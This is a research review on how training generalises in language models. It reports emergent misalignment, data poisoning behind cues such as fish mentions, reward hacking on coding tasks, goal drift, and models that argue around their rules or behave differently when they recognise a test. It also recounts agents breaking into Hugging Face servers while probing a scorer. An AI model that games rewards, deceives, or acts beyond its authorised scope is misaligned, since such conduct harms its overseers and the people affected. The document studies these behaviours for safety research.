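The maze and CoinRun agents learned a single task from scratch, whereas language models are trained in several stages. They first learn to predict text from a huge collection of writing. Developers then fine-tune them by continuing the training on a smaller set of examples, and use RL to reward good answers or completed tasks. These later stages are meant to give a model general aims, such as being honest or refusing to help with serious harm.

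The language-model cases that Shah and colleagues described in 2022 were hard to interpret, partly because it was unclear what InstructGPT's training had rewarded. In more recent experiments, researchers choose the training data themselves and test the model on prompts very different from that data.

### Narrow training with broad effects

In 2025, Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on coding tasks in which the assistant's code always contained security flaws the user hadn't asked for. The model then misbehaved on questions unrelated to code, praising Nazis, lying about facts and giving dangerous medical advice. They called this emergent misalignment, and *Nature* published a version of the work in 2026. *Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026) reports that about 20% of the model's answers were misaligned, rising to 65% when the prompts were worded to evoke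 coding.

Fine-tuning on code was not enough to cause emergent misalignment. *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) recounts that the effect did not appear in models trained on secure code, or on insecure code that the user had requested for teaching. Other researchers have since produced it by training models on bad medical advice, reward exploitation and even unpopular tastes in art and music.

A model that gives bad answers after fine-tuning may have become worse at answering. In *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026) therefore count a change as emergent misalignment only if it appears outside the subject of the training data and is not due to lost ability. They fine-tuned eight open models on 13 datasets and tested them with 3,202 prompts covering eight kinds of misbehaviour, including deception, discrimination and sycophancy. They also trained control models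 on the prompts from 12 of the datasets, paired with good answers. The controls showed almost no increase in misbehaviour, so the test prompts did not cause it.

Models with nearly the same overall misalignment rate often misbehaved in different ways, so the rate alone can't show which aim, if any, a model has acquired. Domingues and colleagues trained each model only once per dataset, so some of the differences may be due to chance.

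The effect can also depend on superficial features of the data. In *An Emergent Mirage* (2026), a few good examples seemed to reverse the misalignment almost immediately, but much of this apparent recovery came from a difference in answer length. Once the researchers evened out the lengths, further training could repeatedly make the models misaligned and then aligned again.

### Misalignment behind a cue

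Harmful examples in real training data are usually mixed with many more good ones. To imitate this, Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4o on 6,000 recipes. In one version, the 20% that were for fish dishes contained a poisonous ingredient, and the rest were harmless. The trained model gave no misaligned answers to a standard set of questions, but some answers became misaligned when the researchers added a reference to fish or the sea to the questions. For example, none of its answers to "How do I make a quick buck?" were misaligned, but 4.3% were when the question was about making a quick buck in the maritime industry. The model was also as accurate as the original GPT-4o on a test of truthfulness, so it had not simply lost ability.

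It makes sense that the model learned a condition, because poisoning only fish dishes fits all the examples. Poisoning every recipe would contradict 80% of them, and poisoning none would contradict the other 20%. But this doesn't explain why the cue also led the model to give bad advice about money, a topic absent from the recipes.

Dubiński and colleagues then mixed insecure code with ordinary helpful conversations. They tested the models with and without an instruction to fill in a template and format the answer as a Python string.

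| Model | Insecure code in training | Misaligned answers, ordinary prompts | Misaligned answers, coding-style prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 20% | under 0.4% | 22.3% |
| GPT-4o | 90% | under 0.4% | 25.0% |
| GPT-4.1 | 20% | under 2.1% | 31.2% |
| GPT-4.1 | 90% | under 2.1% | 43.3% |

A developer who tested with only ordinary prompts would conclude that all four models were safe. Training on good conversations after the insecure code worked better than mixing the two. With 10,000 such conversations, GPT-4o's rate fell to nearly zero on ordinary prompts and 0.41% on coding-style ones.

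Another remedy is inoculation prompting. During training, developers add an instruction that asks for the bad behaviour or excuses it, and they remove that instruction when people use the model. They hope the model will link the behaviour to the instruction without changing how it behaves in general. Dubiński and colleagues tried this on a dataset in which 90 of about 3,090 examples gave answers that matched Adolf Hitler's biography, all in a distinctive format. After ordinary training, GPT-4.1 answered "Hitler" 31% of the time when asked for its name in that format. Training with the instruction "When roleplaying, adopt an unexpected character" cut that rate to almost zero in most runs.

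Repeating the instruction at test time raised the rate to nearly 100%. In some runs, similar or even opposite instructions, such as "Never adopt any unexpected characters", also raised it, but by less. A developer would be unlikely to think of testing for the effect of such instructions.

Two changes made inoculation safer, though neither eliminated misaligned answers. In a separate experiment with deliberately wrong trivia answers, GPT-4.1 gave misaligned answers under the original instruction 11.6% of the time after training on its own answers, compared with 21.6% after training on another model's. Including written reasoning in the training data lowered the rate for DeepSeek-V3.1 from 18.4% to 3.1%.

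### When exploiting the reward spreads

Reward hacking, like training on bad examples, can produce emergent misalignment. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) defines reward hacking as behaviour that maximises the reward while bypassing or harming what the designers intended. For example, a coding model might write a program that passes the tests without solving the problem.

In *Natural emergent misalignment from reward hacking in production RL*, MacDiarmid and colleagues (2025) studied models that learned reward hacking in realistic coding environments at Anthropic. The models also began to misbehave in other ways. According to Dubiński and colleagues, safety training on chat-like prompts then removed the misalignment from chat-like tests, but up to 70% of it remained on some agentic tests, which give a model tools and a task to carry out, often over many steps.

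Developers should expect the shift from chat to agentic work, because they sell the same models for both. The safety training may have taught the models to behave well only in conversations, or it may have weakened a general tendency to misbehave, so that conversations no longer brought it out. Both explanations predict the same test results here, but the first suggests adding agentic examples to the safety training, while the second suggests that the problem could still appear in other unfamiliar settings.

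Standard safety scores can miss differences in agentic behaviour even when the training data are agentic. *Filtering Harmful Actions Isn't Enough* (2026) compared models fine-tuned on different records of agents using tools. The models' scores on benchmarks of truthfulness, toxicity, gender bias and dangerous knowledge worsened by similar amounts, but their rates of agentic misalignment clearly differed. Removing the harmful actions from the records did not remove the misalignment, possibly because traces of it remained in the choice of tools or the order of the steps.

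Current models also differ widely. In *AM-Bench* (2026), Gemini 3 Flash took misaligned actions in 54.6% of cases when it faced both a threat and an opportunity to act on it, while Claude Sonnet 4.6's rate was close to zero. Rates were near zero when there was neither threat nor opportunity. This shows that the situation matters, but the models' training differs in too many ways for the comparison to show what made one more reliable.

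MacDiarmid and colleagues reduced emergent misalignment by 75% to 90% with inoculation prompting. They think that a model learns from human writing to associate cheating with bad character, and that permission to cheat breaks this association. In *Shallow Beliefs* (2026), Jose and Stastny tried to convey a similar message by training Llama-3.3-70B on about 56,000 synthetic documents that presented reward hacking as a way to help developers find flaws. This did not prevent emergent misalignment once the model learned to hack. Permission may therefore need to be in the prompt while the model is learning the behaviour, although the two studies used different models and training.

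### Keeping to a goal during a long task

A model can also move away from a goal without further training. Developers often assign an agent its goal in the system prompt, the instructions at the start of its task. In their *Technical Report* (2025), Arike and colleagues studied whether, as the task goes on, agents show goal drift, meaning behaviour that departs from the assigned goal.

A strong statement of the goal nearly eliminated drift in one of their settings, but it was not enough when the agent had first worked on an instrumental goal meant to serve the main goal later. To find out why, the researchers replaced that first phase with a message that repeated a single token, which kept the text long but left no behaviour to imitate. Drift was lower. In another version, they kept the user's messages but replaced the agent's responses with repeated random sentences, and drift was higher.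 The agents seem to have drifted mainly because they continued a pattern, and less because the goal was far back in the text. Gopher similarly tended to ask a question because all its examples began with one.

More recent agents seem to resist pressure better, but they can still pick up drift from other agents. *Inherited Goal Drift* (2026) placed agents in a simulated hedge fund with instructions to maximise profit, and they mostly kept to this goal under pressure to abandon it. But when given a record in which a weaker agent had already drifted from the goal, they often continued in the same direction. An agent that takes over another's work could face this situation routinely.

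These experiments test whether a model keeps following an instruction, so they provide little evidence about values it learned in training. Resistance to drift is also not always desirable, because it could make an agent with a wrong goal harder to correct.

### Training values that carry over

If the effects of training on a few bad habits can spread, the effects of training on good ones might too. In *Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models*, Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues (2026) tested this at OpenAI. They generated conversations in 12 domains that called for 15 traits, such as truthfulness, fairness and openness to correction. For one model, 5% of the RL used these conversations and 95% used standard data. A comparison model was trained only on standard data, with the same amount of computing power.

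The researchers then ran 53 evaluations that other teams had built separately, with different formats and grading. The model trained on beneficial traits did better on 44 of them, and its average score across all 53 was 9.1 percentage points higher. After correction for the number of comparisons, 30 improvements and three declines were statistically significant.

A second experiment used only health conversations for the 5% and tested the model on other subjects. The model beat the comparison model on 17 of 19 evaluations. The table gives four of the scores, where 100 is best.

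| Evaluation | Standard training | With health conversations |
|---|---|---|
| General misalignment | 84.0 | 87.7 |
| Questions about alignment | 94.0 | 98.3 |
| Avoiding reward hacking on impossible coding tasks | 13.6 | 40.0 |
| Avoiding deception in written reasoning | 59.5 | 66.3 |

The first difference could easily be due to chance. The coding result is more striking, because conversations about health don't show a model what to do when a programming test is impossible to pass. But a score of 40 still means a lot of reward hacking. The comparison also measures behaviour on many kinds of test but does not establish whether one underlying aim produced the improvement.

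Jagadeesh and colleagues then trained the models to give inaccurate or unsafe medical answers. The model with beneficial training lost less of its good behaviour elsewhere and was harder to steer towards harm with prompts. The researchers say more work is needed to find out what produced this resistance.

Character training takes a more direct route by giving a model a consistent personality. Maiya, Bartsch and colleagues (2025), in *Open Character Training*, published a version that anyone can use. They trained three small open models to adopt 11 characters, including a sarcastic one, a loving one and one that hides malice in helpful advice:

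1. They wrote about ten first-person statements describing each character.
2. A larger model answered prompts in that character, and the small model learned to prefer those answers to its own.
3. The small model then wrote descriptions of itself and held conversations with itself, and trained on the 12,000 resulting texts.

To test how deep the change went, the researchers began each conversation with an answer from the original model, then asked the trained model to continue. A classifier tried to identify the character from the continuation. For Llama 3.1 8B, the classifier scored 0.95 out of 1 after all three training steps and 0.79 without the third. When users told the model to stop playing a role, trained characters also held up better on average than those set by a system prompt.

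These tests mainly measure how a model talks. A model can stay sarcastic in any conversation without having a stable view about what to do when honesty has drawbacks. The averages also include the malicious character, so the method makes bad characters harder to dislodge as well as good ones.

*Character Training for Risk-Averse Agents* (2026) applies character training to risk aversion, a preference that affects choices. A Gemma model improved only after more than about two million tokens of training text, and the results for Qwen were weaker. The paper recommends describing who the model is, because "I am risk-averse" applies more widely than a rule for a particular situation. Several other groups have found that explaining values works better than listing rules.

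### What survives training that rewards the opposite?

Brown and Young's maze agents kept some preferences from their first stage of training after learning a second goal. In *It's Just a Small Weapon*, Khursheed, Morris and Roger (2026) ran a harsher test on a language model, rewarding it in the later stage for breaking the rules taught in the earlier one.

The researchers trained gpt-oss-20b, an open reasoning model from OpenAI, on a constitution, a document describing how the model should behave. The rules were to avoid serious harm, be honest, never game an evaluation, prefer certain cheeses and favour America. The original model had neither of the last two preferences, so the researchers could easily use them to check whether the training had worked. The trained models almost always chose the listed cheeses and American companies, which showed that it had.

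The first opposing reward was for answering harmful requests rewritten as mathematics problems. The original model gave harmful answers to 8% of these requests before this training and 82% after 60 steps. The models with character training reached 60% after 60 steps and about the same rate as the original after 120. When the researchers kept rewarding adherence to the constitution on some of the other prompts, the rate after 120 steps was still 65%. Harmful answers increased about as slowly in a model trained on a constitution without the rule against harm, so that rule does not explain the slower increase.

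The models seem to have retained the rule but learned to apply it more narrowly. In 92% of their harmful answers, the written reasoning included an argument that the rules did not apply, for example because a homemade knife was only a small weapon. After the same training, the original model's reasoning included such an argument in 34% of its harmful answers. A model could therefore state its values correctly and still act against them. Reminding the models of the constitution did not restore their refusals.

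The second opposing reward came from coding environments that made cheating easy. The original model's rate of cheating on one set of impossible programming tasks rose from 3% to 38%. The models with character training also learned to cheat, but on short written tasks unlike the coding environments, they cheated only about half as often as the original model. After the training on harmful requests, the original model lied more in another test, while the models with character training lied barely more than before. The preference for certain cheeses mostly survived, but the preference for America often faded.

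The models learned what both rewards encouraged, so neither is a case of goal misgeneralisation. The side effects are more informative about generalisation. Values were weakest where the reward opposed them and partly survived elsewhere. This may explain why values in earlier studies lasted through further training that did not reward the opposite. For example, Schoen and colleagues at Apollo Research and OpenAI developed anti-scheming training in 2025 to prevent covert misbehaviour, and its effect weakened only slightly after more RL on ordinary skills.

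These results also bear on easy-to-hard generalisation, the hope that a value learned on tasks simple enough for people to check will hold on harder ones. Before any opposing reward, character training had reduced cheating on short written tasks, but not on impossible tasks taken from real software projects. The researchers later mixed short questions, some about not gaming a metric, into the coding RL and rewarded answers that followed the constitution. This did not reduce cheating in the coding tasks either. But the questions made up only about a quarter of the training, and longer agentic tasks might work better.

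Khursheed and colleagues found little difference between constitutions that gave a reason for their rules and those that gave none. This conflicts with the advice to explain values, but the reason they tested was unusual because it derived the rules against harm and dishonesty from American interests. They also trained only one small model, once on each constitution, so better reasons or larger models might give a different result.

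### Tests that models can recognise

All these evaluations assume that a model behaves in a test as it would in real use. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) says it has become more common for models to distinguish tests from real use. This is a particular problem for training against covert behaviour. A model that behaves well in an unfamiliar test may have learned not to deceive people, or it may have learned to avoid deception only when someone is likely to be checking. The second rule is a proxy for the first, and a test can't distinguish them if the model recognises it as a test.

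Models can also mistake a real setting for a simulated one. Khursheed and colleagues mention a Claude model that continued to attack real computer systems after arguing that they were simulated.

In a better-known incident in July 2026, OpenAI agents in a cybersecurity evaluation broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, investigated and judged in August that the agents were mainly trying to understand how the evaluation's scorer worked. The agents had noted in their reasoning that the attack was out of scope. This suggests that they knew the limits of the task, and is consistent with them pursuing a score. But understanding the scorer could also have been a step towards some other goal, and nobody tested this by running matching agents with different training or a different scorer. Khursheed and colleagues suggest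 that training that rewards rule-breaking could contribute to such incidents, but their experiment can't show that it did so here.

Internal tests before a release can be just as hard to interpret. If a developer finds that a new model does not reliably stay within its authorised scope, that may be a good reason to withhold the model. But it is weak evidence about whether goals are stable, because the model may never have learned to respect those limits. A controlled test would first establish that the model respects the limits in one setting, then change only the setting.

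### A persona, a context or an inference?

The first of three main explanations for why the effects of narrow training spread is that a model contains something like a set of characters, and training on bad behaviour strengthens a bad one. In 2025, Wang and colleagues found internal features that they linked to a misaligned persona and could use to control emergent misalignment. In the same year, Soligo and colleagues found that training on different harmful datasets changed a model's activations in similar directions.

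If one general character governed a model's behaviour, its scores on different alignment tests should rise and fall together. Jagadeesh and colleagues checked this across a range of OpenAI models. The average correlation between tests was only about 0.11, but a single common factor explained 28% of the variation, more than the 15% to 21% expected by chance. The tests therefore measure something in common, but most of what each one measures is specific to that test.

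The second explanation is that the behaviour stays tied to contexts resembling the training data. Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) tested this with 822 prompts in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*. Before fine-tuning, they recorded the model's activations for each prompt and measured their distance from the average for the training prompts. After fine-tuning on harmful data, the more distant prompts produced less harmful answers, with an average correlation of −0.73 across 12 combinations of model and dataset. This average uses the layer with the strongest correlation in each combination, but many other layers showed the same relation.

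Rewriting the same content as code instead of advice, or the reverse, also changed how misaligned the models became. Misalignment was 52.5% lower on average in the less effective format. The internal directions also depended on format. In one model, the directions from bad medical and bad financial advice had a similarity of 0.77, where 1 means identical, while those from bad medical advice and insecure code had a similarity of −0.04. Removing the insecure-code direction from the model trained on bad medical advice made that model more misaligned.

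This is strong evidence against one bad character that takes over in every setting, but weaker evidence against a character that appears only in some. Dubiński and colleagues favour this combined view because, in their experiments, a cue as narrow as a mention of fishing could bring out broad misbehaviour.

The third explanation is that a model infers what kind of assistant would give the answers in its training data. Someone who secretly inserts security flaws probably has bad intentions, but someone who supplies them to a teacher probably doesn't. This explains why the teaching dataset seemed harmless in the original study and why permission to cheat can prevent wider misbehaviour. But it doesn't explain everything. Dubiński and colleagues found that GPT-4.1 trained on the teaching dataset gave misaligned answers 7.1% of the time when the test prompts also mentioned preparing a class, although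 GPT-4o rarely did. And a model that understood why it had adopted an unexpected character should not adopt one again when told never to.

Domingues and colleagues point out that the evidence for each explanation comes from different models, datasets and training methods, so nobody has tested the explanations against each other. One experiment could train several copies of the same model on identical harmful answers, but vary whether the user had asked for them. If inference matters most, the copies should behave differently even on prompts equally close to their training data. If context matters most, a prompt's closeness to the training data should predict misbehaviour better than whether the user had asked for the harmful answers.

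Developers may be able to predict some of the ways that training a model on one value changes its behaviour on others. *Predicting Alignment Generalization with Value Representations* (2026) found that the model's internal activations while applying each value predicted these changes better than written descriptions of the values did. Developers who judge by how closely related two values look on paper may therefore overestimate or underestimate how much training on one will affect the other.
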